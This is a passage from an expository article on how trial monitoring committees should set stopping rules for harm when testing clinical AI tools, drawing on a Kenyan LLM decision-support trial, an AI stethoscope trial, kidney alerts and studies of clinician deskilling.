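The gap most likely arose because the two groups of clinicians worked in different clinics. Zimmerman, Penda's busiest clinic in the trial, accounted for 23% of patients in the tool arm and 8.6% in the control arm. Pipeline had 90 patients in the tool arm and 585 in the control arm, while Kawangware had 329 and 24. In the earlier rollout, Penda split the clinicians within each clinic, which prevents most of this imbalance. The trial's investigators randomised clinicians in blocks of four, six or eight, and the paper does not mention stratifying by clinic.

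If patients at Zimmerman were more likely to fail treatment whoever treated them, the crude comparison makes the tool look worse than it is. Suppose the tool reduces the risk of failure by 23% everywhere, and that without it 7.1% of patients fail treatment at Zimmerman and 1.5% elsewhere. We would then expect 102 failures with the tool and 94 without it, exactly as observed. A fivefold difference between clinics is large, but many other clinics were also unbalanced, so smaller differences across several of them could have the same effect.

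The model also allows clinicians to differ, so it gives each patient of the busiest clinicians less weight, whereas the crude rate counts every patient equally. If a few busy clinicians in the tool arm had unusually many failures, the crude rate would rise more than the adjusted one. This is a reason for some caution about using the model in a harm rule, because patients of busy clinicians can be harmed like anyone else.

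A harm rule should nevertheless use an estimate adjusted for clinic, because a difference that existed before anyone switched the tool on is not evidence about the tool. Adjustment also protects patients, since the crude counts could have concealed a real harm if the tool arm had happened to get the healthier clinics. But the investigators have to choose the method before the trial starts. A committee that sees 102 failures against 94 and then finds a model in which the tool looks beneficial has good reason to be suspicious, even if the model is right.

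The choice of adjustment variables also matters. Agweyu and colleagues report a second adjusted odds ratio of 0.72, from a model that includes age, sex and diagnosis, among other variables. Adjusting for age and sex is harmless, but the clinician makes the diagnosis with the tool's help, and the tool is supposed to change it. Suppose that bad advice leads clinicians to record pneumonia as a cold, and that these patients then get worse. Comparing patients with the same recorded diagnosis can hide some of this harm, because it is attributed to the diagnosis, and so make the tool look safer than it is. A harm analysis should adjust only for variables settled before the tool could affect them.

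At an early look, even the right model may not work, because 20 failures spread over 16 clinics and 103 clinicians are too few to estimate how the clinics differ. A simpler method compares the arms within each clinic and combines the results, but a clinic such as Kawangware, with 24 control patients in the entire trial, contributes almost nothing. Stratifying the randomisation by clinic is a better solution because it makes the crude and adjusted results similar from the start.

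The committee should see both the crude and the adjusted estimates. If only the crude estimate crosses the boundary, the committee can ask for the results by clinic and, if the cases look serious, hide the warnings while it waits. Pausing the trial when either estimate crosses would raise the false-alarm rate at a single look from 5% to at most 10%. That may be acceptable for a pause, but probably not for ending the trial.

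### Is a treatment failure a harm?

Treatment failures accumulate about six times as fast as serious events because they include milder outcomes. Most of the 196 failures didn't involve a death or a hospital admission, so a stopping boundary based on this composite mainly measures whether patients came back still unwell or had some other problem with their care. It can miss the harm from a tool that causes a few deaths while helping many people with minor infections.

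Repeat visits are also an ambiguous sign of harm. In the earlier study at the same clinics, Korom and colleagues found that 7.9% of patients who had received inappropriate medication sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who had received only appropriate medication. Patients who expected an antibiotic and got one may have been satisfied, whether or not they needed it. They may also have been less ill at the start. A tool that persuades clinicians to stop prescribing unnecessary antibiotics could therefore increase repeat visits and move the trial towards its harm boundary, while a tool that encourages overprescribing could look safe.

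Hospital admission has a similar problem, because a good tool may send more sick patients to hospital. NPR describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose whose raised heart rate triggered a yellow warning. The clinical officer listened to his heart, heard a murmur and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect that may need surgery. If a harm rule counted every referral or operation, this child would count against the tool. Agweyu and colleagues limited their outcome to unplanned escalation, which helps if the physicians judging the events can tell planned from unplanned escalation.

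The 14-day window excludes slow harms. A missed cancer or untreated high blood pressure will hardly ever cause a treatment failure within two weeks. Longer follow-up would catch more of these harms, but in a trial that enrols for 12 weeks, the results would arrive too late to stop the trial early.

### Better notes and healthier patients

Investigators who can't wait for outcomes can measure the quality of care instead. They give independent physicians a sample of the clinicians' notes, without saying who had the tool, and ask them to look for mistakes. Such process measures provide evidence quickly because mistakes are common.

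Korom and colleagues used this method in a study of 39,849 visits at 15 of Penda's clinics in early 2025 (the two groups in the analysis total 39,579). A panel of 108 physicians rated 5,666 of the visits. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The published figures imply that treatment errors fell from about 57% of visits to 49%. At rates like these, a trial would need only about 1,100 reviewed visits, before allowing for clustering, for an 80% chance of detecting an equally large increase in errors.

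But patients' own reports hardly differed. In a follow-up call eight days after the visit, which only about 39% of patients answered, 3.8% of the tool group and 4.3% of the other group said they were not feeling better. Chance could easily explain that difference. The randomised trial then found the same pattern. In a sample of 2,000 visits, the odds that reviewers approved of the treatment plan were 71% higher with the tool, but treatment failure did not differ significantly.

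One explanation is that most errors have no consequences within two weeks. If 57% of visits contain a treatment error but only 2% of patients fail treatment, at most one error in 28 leads to a failure. Avoiding 72 typical errors per 1,000 visits would then prevent two or three failures at best, and a trial would need more than 90,000 patients to detect that, even without clustering. Likewise, a tool that added 72 errors per 1,000 visits might cause only two or three extra failures. The example trial would have about a 17% chance of detecting them at its final analysis, even with a boundary of 1.645. The reviewed notes would then be a much better way to detect harm than the outcomes.

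A less reassuring explanation is that the tool improves the notes more than the care. AI Consult reads what the clinician has written and flags gaps, so clinicians write more. By the end of the earlier study, a typical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. Reviewers who see only the notes may mistake fuller notes for better care. When Korom and colleagues had two language models review the notes, the estimated reductions in treatment errors were 19% and 22%, compared with 13% when physicians reviewed them. Korom and colleagues suggest that part of this may come from Goodhart's law, by which a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it.

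The ratings were also noisy. Two physicians who rated the same visit agreed on whether it contained an error only a little more often than chance, with a kappa of 0.22 to 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. *AI-based clinical support in the real world*, a commentary from the University of California, San Francisco, adds that the unusually high baseline error rates and a non-standard way of measuring diagnostic errors may have inflated the reductions.

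In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) tested chart review directly at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Community health workers examined a patient, drafted a care plan, and then revised it after feedback from a language model. A physician at the clinic independently examined the same patient, provided the treatment, and later rated both versions of the plan without knowing which was which. Of the 660 visits, 491 had properly randomised labels for these ratings.

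Physicians at a university hospital who saw only the written notes preferred the revised plans, but the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. Laboratory results were also mixed. The feedback led health workers to drop malaria tests that would have been negative, but to add tests for urinary infections and anaemia that came back negative. It did not significantly increase the number of these conditions they found. The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and overwhelmingly found the feedback helpful.

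An improvement reported by reviewers who see only the notes is therefore weak evidence that patients are safe. A deterioration is more informative, because the reviewers would be finding more mistakes even though the tool tends to make notes look better. A stopping rule can use chart review as a reason to pause the trial, but never as a reason to ignore worsening outcomes. The Nigerian design also avoids the risk entirely, since no patient received treatment based on the model's advice, so investigators could use it before a trial to look for dangerous advice.

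### Counting unsafe advice

Experts can also judge the advice itself, and this evidence arrives faster than any other. In the Kenyan trial, the panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 42 (4.2%) as unsafe or inappropriate, 31 of them somewhat and 11 plainly so. In the earlier study, 35% to 45% of visits with the tool triggered a red alert at the first check. If the trial was similar, the 500 or so tool-arm patients at the first review would have had about 200 red alerts, about eight of them unsafe or inappropriate. A committee could have read these eight cases within days, without waiting for patient outcomes.

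Whether unsafe advice injures patients depends on how clinicians respond to it, and clinicians in this trial did not dependably screen out bad advice. They followed 19.5% of the reviewed alerts fully and 57.3% partly. If they treated unsafe advice like the rest, they followed about 8 of the 42 unsafe alerts fully and 24 partly. The panel considered the clinician's decision to follow or reject the advice unjustified in 716 of the 1,000 cases. Clinicians rejected the advice outright in only 232 cases, so at least 484 of the unjustified decisions were to follow it fully or partly.

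An audit of an earlier version, used at the same clinics in mid-2024, is more worrying. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues, 2026) reports that physicians reviewed 1,469 records and found actively harmful recommendations in 115. Clinicians kept the harmful recommendations in their final notes in 67 of these cases. In 118 cases, the tool fully removed a risk from the clinician's original notes. Whether patients were better off overall depends on how serious the 67 and the 118 cases were, which the counts don't measure.

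The standard for "harmful" also varies with the reviewer. Korom and colleagues report that, before this audit, Penda's own quality team checked 100 randomly chosen cases from the same version and found no unsafe advice. If the true rate had been the 7.8% found in the later audit, the chance of finding none would have been about one in 3,000. The prompts may have changed between the two reviews, but the reviewers probably applied different standards too. A threshold for unsafe advice, such as pausing the tool at 5%, means little unless the protocol specifies who judges the advice and includes examples to guide them.

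Reviewing only red alerts also misses the harm a tool causes by failing to warn. A green tick can reassure a clinician who was about to ask another question. Korom and colleagues describe three safety reports in which AI Consult failed to suggest a safer alternative, including one in which a woman in early pregnancy received a drug she should not have had. To catch such cases, the reviewers would also need to check a random sample of green results.

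An unsafe-advice count is therefore most useful for decisions about the tool itself. If several bad alerts concern children's doses, the investigators can switch off that type of warning the same day, whatever the z-statistic for treatment failure. The count cannot replace the comparison between the arms, because clinicians without the tool also make dangerous decisions, and the count does not measure how many of those the tool prevents.

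### The AI stethoscope

The British TRICORDER trial used a broader set of interim measures. Its electronic stethoscope records heart sounds and an electrocardiogram for 15 seconds, and software reports whether the patient may have heart failure, atrial fibrillation (an irregular heart rhythm) or valve disease. The investigators randomised general practices and let doctors decide when to use the device.

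The protocol by Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2025), *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*, planned an interim analysis six months after the first practice was randomised. Any of three findings would prompt action: fewer than five recordings per practice per month, incomplete installation, or a difference in the use of diagnostic tests "affecting patient safety". The listed responses included interviews, more training, newer equipment and moving devices to other practices, but not withdrawing the stethoscope. The steering committee could stop the trial for futility after 12 months, but not at six, because an effect on earlier detection takes time to appear.

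Diagnostic tests are worth monitoring because the device will flag some patients who do not have heart failure. Each of them might need a blood test and perhaps a heart scan, which can cause worry and lengthen the queue for others. Data on tests also accumulate much faster than data on deaths. But the protocol does not specify how large a difference in testing would affect safety, and the device is partly meant to work by increasing testing. The number of tests per confirmed diagnosis would be easier to turn into a rule, since it rises only when the extra tests lead to few diagnoses.

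The protocol also kept the committee from knowing which group had the stethoscopes. If testing differed between the groups, a blinded committee couldn't tell whether the device had caused too many tests or too few. However, the interim report would probably have shown which group was which, because it included how often each practice used the device.

*Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)* (Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of the trial, which randomised 205 practices with more than 1.5 million registered patients. The rate of new heart failure diagnoses with the device was 0.94 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.86 to 1.02). If fewer diagnoses count as harm, because the device may have falsely reassured doctors, the result has a z of about 1.4 towards harm, just short of a lax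 stopping boundary.

The crude figures look worse than the published ratio. Medcalf, *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions*, Imperial College London's account of the trial, gives 1,342 new cases in the stethoscope group and 1,984 in the other. That is 1.9 against 2.3 per 1,000 registered patients, a ratio of 0.82. The published ratio presumably reflects an adjustment or a different count of patient-years. As in Kenya, a committee with only the raw counts would have been more worried than one with the model's estimate.

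False reassurance is unlikely to explain either ratio. Doctors made only 12,725 recordings among 701,933 registered patients, so at most 1.8% of patients had the examination. If those patients had started with an average risk of some rare harm and the device had tripled it, the rate in the whole group would have risen by less than 4%, which the trial could not have distinguished from chance. A trigger for low use is therefore also a safety measure, since comparing the two arms can't detect harm from a tool that clinicians rarely use. Practices averaged about 11 recordings a month over the year, twice the trigger. But an investigator quoted by Medcalf said that use declined over time in some practices because the device added steps to routine care.

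In StatsChat's *Waiting for the details* (2026), the biostatistician Thomas Lumley points out that comparing only the patients who had the examination with selected control patients does not give randomised evidence. Heart failure diagnoses were 2.33 times as frequent among the examined patients in this comparison, and early news reports presented this as the trial's result. The analysis included only about half of the examined patients, and it depends on how well the investigators matched them to patients in the control group. A reader's comment on the post notes that the examined patients were older and more often had high blood pressure and kidney disease.

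In a safety analysis, the same selection would make the device look dangerous. Doctors use a heart test when they are worried about a patient's heart, so more of the examined patients would die, whatever the software reported. A harm rule for a rarely used tool has to either keep everyone in the comparison and accept the loss of power, or restrict the comparison to patients whom the investigators can identify in the same way in both arms. AI Consult's silent mode makes this restriction possible by recording which control patients would have drawn a red warning at the first check, before any advice on that visit could change the notes. The two groups still become less comparable over time, because clinicians with the tool learn to avoid red warnings, which changes the mix of patients who draw them.

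## When the effect differs between clinics or changes during the trial

Most stopping rules assume that the tool has the same effect in every clinic and every week. The expected z grows with the square root of the information only if later patients respond like earlier ones, and a forecast of the final result applies the effect so far to everyone still to come. The false-alarm rates don't need this assumption, because they describe a tool that does nothing to anyone at any time. For such a tool, a harm boundary of 1.645 gives the false alarms calculated earlier, even if some clinics have sicker patients than others. If the tool does have an effect, the committee sees an average that may not match the effect in any clinic or any week.

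### A kidney alert in six hospitals

*Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) tested a pop-up that told clinicians a patient's kidneys were suddenly failing. A fixed rule, not AI, triggered it when creatinine, a waste product the kidneys remove from the blood, rose by a set amount. The record software randomised 6,030 patients in six American hospitals over 22 months. Patients were randomised individually because each inpatient has many clinicians. The main outcome was worsening kidney injury, dialysis or death within 14 days.

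| Outcome | Hospitals | Alert | Usual care | Relative risk (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main outcome | All six | 21.3% | 20.9% | 1.02 (0.93 to 1.13) |
| Main outcome | Two non-teaching | 24.3% | 16.3% | 1.49 (1.12 to 1.98) |
| Death | Four teaching | 7.9% | 9.0% | 0.89 (0.74 to 1.06) |
| Death | Two non-teaching | 15.6% | 8.6% | 1.82 (1.22 to 2.72) |

Overall, 8.9% of patients died in each arm. With the alert, the non-teaching hospitals had about 27 more deaths than expected from the death rate among their control patients, and the teaching hospitals had about 28 fewer, so the differences cancelled out.

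The monitoring board made four assessments, including one formal interim analysis at half the planned recruitment. The guideline was to stop for benefit at a p-value of 0.001 or less and for harm at 0.005 or less, so stopping for harm required weaker evidence. The board only analysed the hospitals together, and the pooled result was never close to either limit.

Testing the two non-teaching hospitals separately might not have helped much. At the end of the trial, their p-value for the main outcome was 0.006, which just misses the harm limit, and their p-value for deaths was 0.003. If half of their patients had been in the interim analysis and the true effect on deaths was as large as the final estimate, a separate test would have had about a one in four chance of crossing the limit. The real chance was probably lower, because these hospitals started using the alert later than the first ones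 did.

It is also uncertain whether the alert caused any deaths. Wilson and colleagues had planned to look at each hospital, but they grouped the hospitals by teaching status only after seeing the results. Their test of whether the alert's effect on deaths differed among the six hospitals gave a p-value of 0.05, which is a fairer measure than 0.003 of how surprising the result was. They also looked for a mechanism, but extra intravenous fluids, other drugs and the number of competing alerts did not explain the deaths. However, an unusually lucky control group doesn't explain them either, because the control patients' risk of death matched the hospitals' earlier record. Adjusting for patients' characteristics only reduced the relative risk to 1.58.

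Later evidence hasn't settled the question. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults*, a 2024 trial, notes in its introduction that an earlier randomised trial found more dialysis among surgical patients with an alert. That is a different harm in a different subgroup, so it hardly counts as a replication. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) combined 13 studies with 41,837 patients and found no link between alerts and lower mortality, though kidney injury progressed less often with alerts. Because these results are averages, they can't show whether alerts are dangerous in some hospitals.

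Wilson and colleagues had not asked patients for consent, partly because they thought an informational alert was unlikely to affect anyone's welfare. They later wrote that their assumption of minimal risk was wrong. The South Korean cardiac-arrest investigators made a similar assumption when they set no criteria for switching the system off.

### One rule for the average, or one for each clinic

Suppose the example trial's clinicians work in 16 clinics of equal size, the same number as in the Kenyan trial, and the investigators randomise clinicians within each clinic. Each arm of a clinic then has about six clinicians, 280 patients and five or six expected bad outcomes. The standard error of the difference within one clinic is four times that of the whole trial, or about 1.45 percentage points.

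If a committee tests each clinic once, at the end of the trial, with a z boundary of 1.645, each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm. Across 16 clinics, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or 56%. If the committee tests every clinic at all four looks, the chance is about 88%. To keep the overall chance at 5% with a single look, it would need a boundary of 2.73 in each clinic.

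That correction greatly reduces power. If the tool triples the risk in one clinic, from 2% to 6%, a test in that clinic detects the harm about 63% of the time with a boundary of 1.645, but only about 23% of the time with a boundary of 2.73. Testing only the trial-wide average would detect it about 17% of the time. These figures are approximate because there are so few events.

As a compromise, a hierarchical rule pulls each clinic's observed effect towards the average across clinics, just as the Bayesian model described earlier pulled each clinician's risk towards the average of her arm. The pull is stronger when τ, the standard deviation of the true effects between clinics, is small.

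The committee acts when the probability of harm in a clinic exceeds 95%. The next table compares this rule with separate tests, assuming a single analysis at the end of the trial and an average effect known to be zero.

| Rule | z needed in a clinic | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Separate tests at 5% | 1.645 | 56% |
| Separate tests, corrected for 16 clinics | 2.73 | 5% |
| Hierarchical, τ = 0.5 points | 5.0 | almost 0 |
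| Hierarchical, τ = 1 point | 2.9 | 3% |
| Hierarchical, τ = 2 points | 2.0 | 29% |

The result depends heavily on τ, the amount by which the effect varies between clinics, and τ is hard to estimate from 16 small clinics. If the investigators assume that clinics hardly differ, almost nothing observed in one clinic can trigger the rule. The protocol therefore has to specify a prior for τ.

The hierarchical rule also uses the results of the other clinics. With τ at one point, the z needed in a suspicious clinic falls from 2.9 to 2.2 if the average effect is half a point towards harm, and rises to 3.6 if it is half a point towards benefit. This is sensible when clinics are alike, but if one group of clinics really is different, good results elsewhere delay the alarm in that group.

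In the kidney trial, the two non-teaching hospitals, treated as one site, had an estimated relative risk of death of 1.82. If we assume that the average effect across hospitals is zero and that 95% of hospitals have a true relative risk between 0.68 and 1.48, the estimate shrinks to about 1.34 and the probability of harm is 98%. If the range is only 0.82 to 1.22, the estimate shrinks to about 1.12 and the probability is 90%. A committee using a 95% threshold would act under the first assumption and wait under the second.

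It may be better to group the clinics before the trial by a feature that could plausibly change the tool's effect, such as whether a senior doctor is on site to question bad advice. Suppose the tool doubles the risk from 2% to 4% in two of the 16 clinics and lowers it by about 0.3 percentage points in the rest. The average effect is then zero, so the trial-wide rule raises only false alarms. Testing the two clinics together, with a threshold of 1.645, would detect the harm about 49% of the time. Testing both groups separately at a single look raises the false-alarm rate only from 5% to about 10%. Choosing the right feature is difficult, and nobody in the kidney trial seems to have expected teaching status to matter.

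A sign of possible harm in one clinic doesn't have to end the whole trial. The investigators can hide the tool's warnings there, check the records and continue the trial elsewhere. They should keep that clinic's patients in the overall analysis, because removing clinics with bad results makes the tool look better than it is.

Differences between clinics also make the average effect a less certain guide to the effect elsewhere. If the true effects vary with a standard deviation of one point, the standard error for clinics in general is 0.44 points instead of 0.36. More patients in the same 16 clinics don't reduce this added uncertainty, so the information fraction after 30 patients per clinician is 53% rather than 43%. The smaller standard error is the right one for protecting the trial's own patients, because they attend these 16 clinics.

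### Why the effect changes over time

Clinicians benefit more from a tool as they learn to use it. If they also learn medicine from it, the benefit persists after the tool is removed. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, tried to separate these effects. Thirteen Norwegian endoscopists performed colonoscopies before they had software that marks possible polyps, while they had it, and after its removal. The software seems to have helped the seven less experienced ones without teaching them much. The share of their examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software. After its removal the share was 36.3%, but their patients were by then older and less likely to have inflammatory bowel disease, and the adjusted odds were almost the same as at the start (ratio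 1.03, 95% interval 0.79 to 1.34).

Clinicians can also draw the wrong lesson from a tool. *2-Step Agent* (Nyberg, Tugnoli and colleagues, 2026) describes a doctor who sees a prediction that a cancer patient will die within two months. She may treat aggressively if she thinks the model was trained on data from patients who received little treatment, but choose palliative care if she thinks they received the strongest treatment available. In the paper's simulations, a single mistaken belief of this kind could make outcomes worse than with no tool, even when the model was sound and the user perfectly rational.

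Use of a tool can also fall. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) reports a four-week trial of SHAKED, a system built on several language models, with 1,138 patients in two parallel emergency units, only one of which had the system. Reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs appropriate, but doctors' use fell from 68% to 30%. Each additional hour on shift reduced the odds that a doctor would open SHAKED by 28%. At that rate, a doctor who uses it for half of her patients at the start of a shift uses it for about 12% six hours later.

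If a tool's effect is proportional to its use, and use falls steadily from 68% to 30% during the example trial, a tool that halves the risk at the start lowers it by only 36% on average over the whole trial. This decline in use reduces the power to detect the benefit from 89% to about 59%. For a tool that raises the risk from 2% to 3% at the start, it reduces the power to detect the harm from 70% to about 45%. A committee that sees a fading effect should therefore check the usage logs before drawing conclusions about the tool's advice.

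Use doesn't always fall, and it varies a lot between clinicians and sites. In the mid-2024 audit of the Kenyan tool, Agweyu and colleagues found that the clinic with the lowest uptake used it in 29% of consultations in July and 45% in September, by which time another clinic had reached 81%. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* describes a one-month hospital pilot in which 18 of 28 physicians used the model daily and five gave up after trying it. An early analysis may therefore include mostly patients whose clinicians barely used the tool, and any effect it finds may come mostly from the clinicians who were keenest to use it.

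Growing reliance is harder to notice because usage can look normal. Suppose 4% of a tool's recommendations are unsafe. A clinician who catches 80% of them in the first month follows unsafe advice in 0.8% of cases. If she comes to trust the tool and catches only 40%, the figure triples to 2.4%, although the software hasn't changed. There is more evidence that people follow bad advice from AI than that they become more likely to do so over time. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews experiments in which readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI was wrong, and a trial in which even doctors trained in AI literacy followed erroneous advice. These experiments compare the effects of good and bad advice, but don't measure how a doctor's response changes over months of use. A trial could measure the trend directly by reviewing a fixed number of unsafe recommendations each month and recording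 how many the clinicians followed.

### Loss of skill and the control arm

A clinician who relies on a tool may get worse at working without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres. After the centres introduced polyp-detection software, the date of an examination determined whether the software was used. The share of examinations without the software that found at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancer) fell from 28.4% in the three months before its introduction to 22.4% in the three months after. The 95% confidence interval for the difference was −10.5 to −1.6 percentage points.

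According to ICT&Health's *AI "assistance" during colonoscopy may impair endoscopist skills* (2025), the rate in examinations with the software was 25.3%. That was 2.9 points higher than on days without it, but 3.1 points lower than before anyone had it. Neither difference is statistically significant, but they show how a tool could worsen results in the control arm and then look good by comparison. This can happen whenever the same clinicians treat patients in both arms, which is another reason to randomise clinicians, so that those in the control arm keep whatever skill they had.

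The fall in the Polish study may not reflect a loss of skill. The study is a before-and-after comparison, and the later patients were slightly younger, although the fall remained after adjustment for age and sex. The Hospitalist reports that the decline was stronger in centres with higher starting rates, but that would also happen if those rates had been high by chance in the few months before the software arrived.

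Pedersen and colleagues found no such loss among their six experienced endoscopists, whose adjusted odds of finding a polyp after the software's removal were 0.93 times the original odds. The interval, 0.76 to 1.12, excludes a fall as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69 but not a moderate one. The Polish endoscopists were also still using the software on other days, while the Norwegian ones had stopped, so a loss that fades once endoscopists stop using the software could explain both results. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, offers some further reassurance. According to Pedersen and colleagues, it found no decline in detection without the software, though the endoscopists' growing experience could have masked a loss.

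Even a temporary loss makes a pause risky. If clinicians have stopped checking for something the tool usually catches, hiding the warnings could leave their patients worse off than patients who never had the tool. The committee might then mistake the deterioration for proof that the tool had been helping. Before any pause, the investigators should tell clinicians which checks the software will no longer perform, and they should keep measuring outcomes during the pause.

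### How an early effect hides a later one

Suppose the tool in the example trial lowers the risk from 2% to 1% for each clinician's first 30 patients, while she still questions its advice. Then she starts accepting the advice without checking it, and the tool raises the risk to 3% for her remaining 60 patients. In the reverse case, the tool raises the risk to 3% while clinicians learn to use it and then lowers it to 1%. The table gives the expected z at each look, first from all the data so far and then from only each clinician's newest 30 patients.

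| Patients per clinician | Benefit then harm, all data | Benefit then harm, newest 30 | Harm then benefit, all data | Harm then benefit, newest 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2.1 benefit | 2.1 benefit | 1.6 harm | 1.6 harm |
| 60 | 0 | 1.6 harm | 0 | 2.1 benefit |
| 90 | 0.9 harm | 1.6 harm | 1.0 benefit | 2.1 benefit |

In the first case, the trial has a 13% chance of stopping for benefit after 30 patients per clinician, just before the tool becomes dangerous. If the trial continues, the committee typically sees no difference after 60 patients per clinician, because the tool has by then prevented about 15 bad outcomes and caused about 15. Even at the end, when the tool has caused 30 bad outcomes, the cumulative result has only about a 22% chance of exceeding 1.645. The result from each clinician's latest 30 patients alone would have about a 49% chance of exceeding 1.645 after 60 patients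 per clinician, a third of the trial earlier.

In the reverse case, a lax harm boundary stops the trial by the second look 54% of the time, and nobody learns that the tool would later have halved the risk. A forecast wouldn't prevent this, because it extends the early harm to all later patients. However, the committee can't know at the second look that clinicians will improve. The usual remedy is a training period whose patients don't count towards the main result. Budzyń and colleagues, for instance, left out the first 100 colonoscopies each centre did after introducing the software. A harm rule should still count those patients, because injuries during training matter as much as later ones.

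A committee worried about late harm can apply the harm boundary to recent patients as well as to the cumulative data. With the 1.645 boundary, adding tests of the newest 30 patients at the third and fourth looks raises the false-alarm rate from 12.5% to at most 22.5%. That is high for a rule that ends the trial but may be acceptable for one that starts a review of case records and usage logs.

The committee could instead test whether the effect has changed, but such tests have little power. In the example trial, the standard error for the change between the first 30 patients and the last 60 is 0.62 points, compared with 0.36 for the overall effect. A one-point change is as hard to detect as an overall effect of less than 0.6 points. Wilson and colleagues had far more events and found no sign that the kidney alert's effect changed over time (p = 0.90). In a trial with 100 or 200 events, a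 similar p-value would give little reassurance that the effect was stable.

### When the tool itself changes

Developers can change an AI tool in an afternoon by switching to a newer language model, rewriting its instructions or adjusting how often it warns, whereas a drug's composition usually stays the same throughout a trial. After an update, the pooled z is still a valid test of whether any version had an effect. But if it crosses the boundary for harm, investigators can no longer tell from that result which version caused the harm. The average effect may also be that of a mixture of versions that no clinic will ever use.

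The cleanest solution is to freeze the tool's version until the trial ends. This is reasonable for a trial that enrols for 11 weeks, provided the investigators can still fix a dangerous fault. Over a year or more, a freeze is harder to defend, because patients may miss out on a better version and the result may apply to software that is no longer used. A hospital that uses a vendor's hosted model may not control the version, so before the trial starts it should get a written commitment from the vendor to freeze it.

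Investigators could instead treat every update as a new trial with its own allowed error rate. If each of four versions has a 5% chance of a false alarm for harm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 18.5%. That seems acceptable, since each version may bring a new danger to patients. It is harder to accept for benefit, because a developer who tests four useless versions at 2.5% each has a 9.6% chance of at least one positive result. Each version also gets only a quarter of the patients. The trial would have about 45% power to detect a version that halves the risk, or 26% if the four versions had to share the 2.5%.

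The remaining option is to analyse the versions separately but give the older data some weight in the new version's estimate. The model treats the new version's effect as the old one's plus an unknown change, with a prior for how large that change is likely to be. Suppose an update comes halfway through the example trial and the prior gives the change a standard deviation of half a percentage point. The old version's data then get a weight of about 29% in the estimate for the new one. The table gives the chance of a harm alarm at the final analysis with a 95% threshold, where a harmful version is one that raises the risk from 2% to 3%.

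| Analysis | Only the new version is harmful | Both are harmful | Only the old version is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool all patients | 37% | 80% | 37% |
| New version's patients only | 61% | 61% | 5% |
| Partial weight for old data | 48% | 73% | 16% |

In the last column an alarm is a mistake, because the update has already fixed the problem. Pooling works best if the update changed nothing important and worst if it did. The partial weight avoids the worst results of both alternatives, but it depends on a prior. The developer should not set that prior alone, because they will usually think the change is minor.

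The investigators can base that prior on evidence by running the new version silently beside the old one before switching. If the two give different advice in only 0.5% of visits, the update can hardly change the risk by more than half a percentage point, unless the advice on one patient also affects how clinicians treat others. Language models sometimes answer the same question differently, so the investigators should also run the old version twice to see how often its advice changes between runs. They should compare warnings and recommended actions, since a change of wording may not matter.

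If developers change the tool after a run of bad outcomes, results will probably improve by chance even if the change did nothing. If the error budget restarts with each version, a developer who has seen the interim results by arm could also time an update to avoid crossing the harm boundary. The protocol should therefore leave the timing of ordinary updates to people who haven't seen those results. When a dangerous fault needs fixing at once, the committee should keep counting the harm already observed until the new version has enough patients of its own.

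## How far the rules should lean towards stopping for harm

An analyst can calculate how often each harm boundary raises a false alarm and how much harm it misses, but someone still has to choose a boundary. Trialists usually accept weaker evidence for stopping a trial for harm than for stopping it for benefit, as they did in the heart-failure and kidney-alert trials. The US regulator also describes the threshold for harm as usually the lower of the two, according to a summary by the law firm King & Spalding, *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Use of Data Monitoring Committees*.

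Even so, fewer trials stop for harm than for benefit. In *The use of interim data and Data Monitoring Committee recommendations* (2008), Tharmanathan, Calvert and colleagues searched the 2000 to 2005 issues of eight major journals and found 586 randomised trials that reported an interim analysis or a monitoring committee. Of these, 53 stopped early for benefit, 22 for harm and 28 for futility. We can't tell from these counts whether the harm thresholds were low enough, because investigators mostly test treatments they expect to work and many trials that end early are never published.

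### The case for asymmetry

Patients in a cluster trial often don't choose whether the tool is used in their care. E-MOTIVE, the maternity trial in 80 facilities, counted the outcomes of all vaginal births without recruiting women individually, and patients in the kidney-alert trial were not asked for consent. A patient harmed by the tool is worse off than she would have been with ordinary care, whereas a control patient who misses out on a good tool still gets the ordinary care she came for.

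Lack of patient consent is a good reason to lean towards stopping for harm when the tool is new to the clinic. It is a weaker reason when the clinic would have introduced the tool anyway, because the trial then exposes fewer patients than an ordinary rollout. Lack of consent can also justify closer oversight instead of a lower threshold for stopping. According to FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), American rules require a monitoring committee only for emergency research conducted without every patient's consent.

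A second argument is that withdrawing a tool needs less proof than adopting one. Clinics managed before the tool existed, so anyone who wants to introduce it should have to show that it works, and nobody should have to prove harm to justify keeping usual care. But this argument is about what clinics should use, and a committee can agree that nobody should adopt the tool yet and still want more data. The argument also assumes that clinics can easily return to usual care, which may not be true once clinicians rely on the tool.

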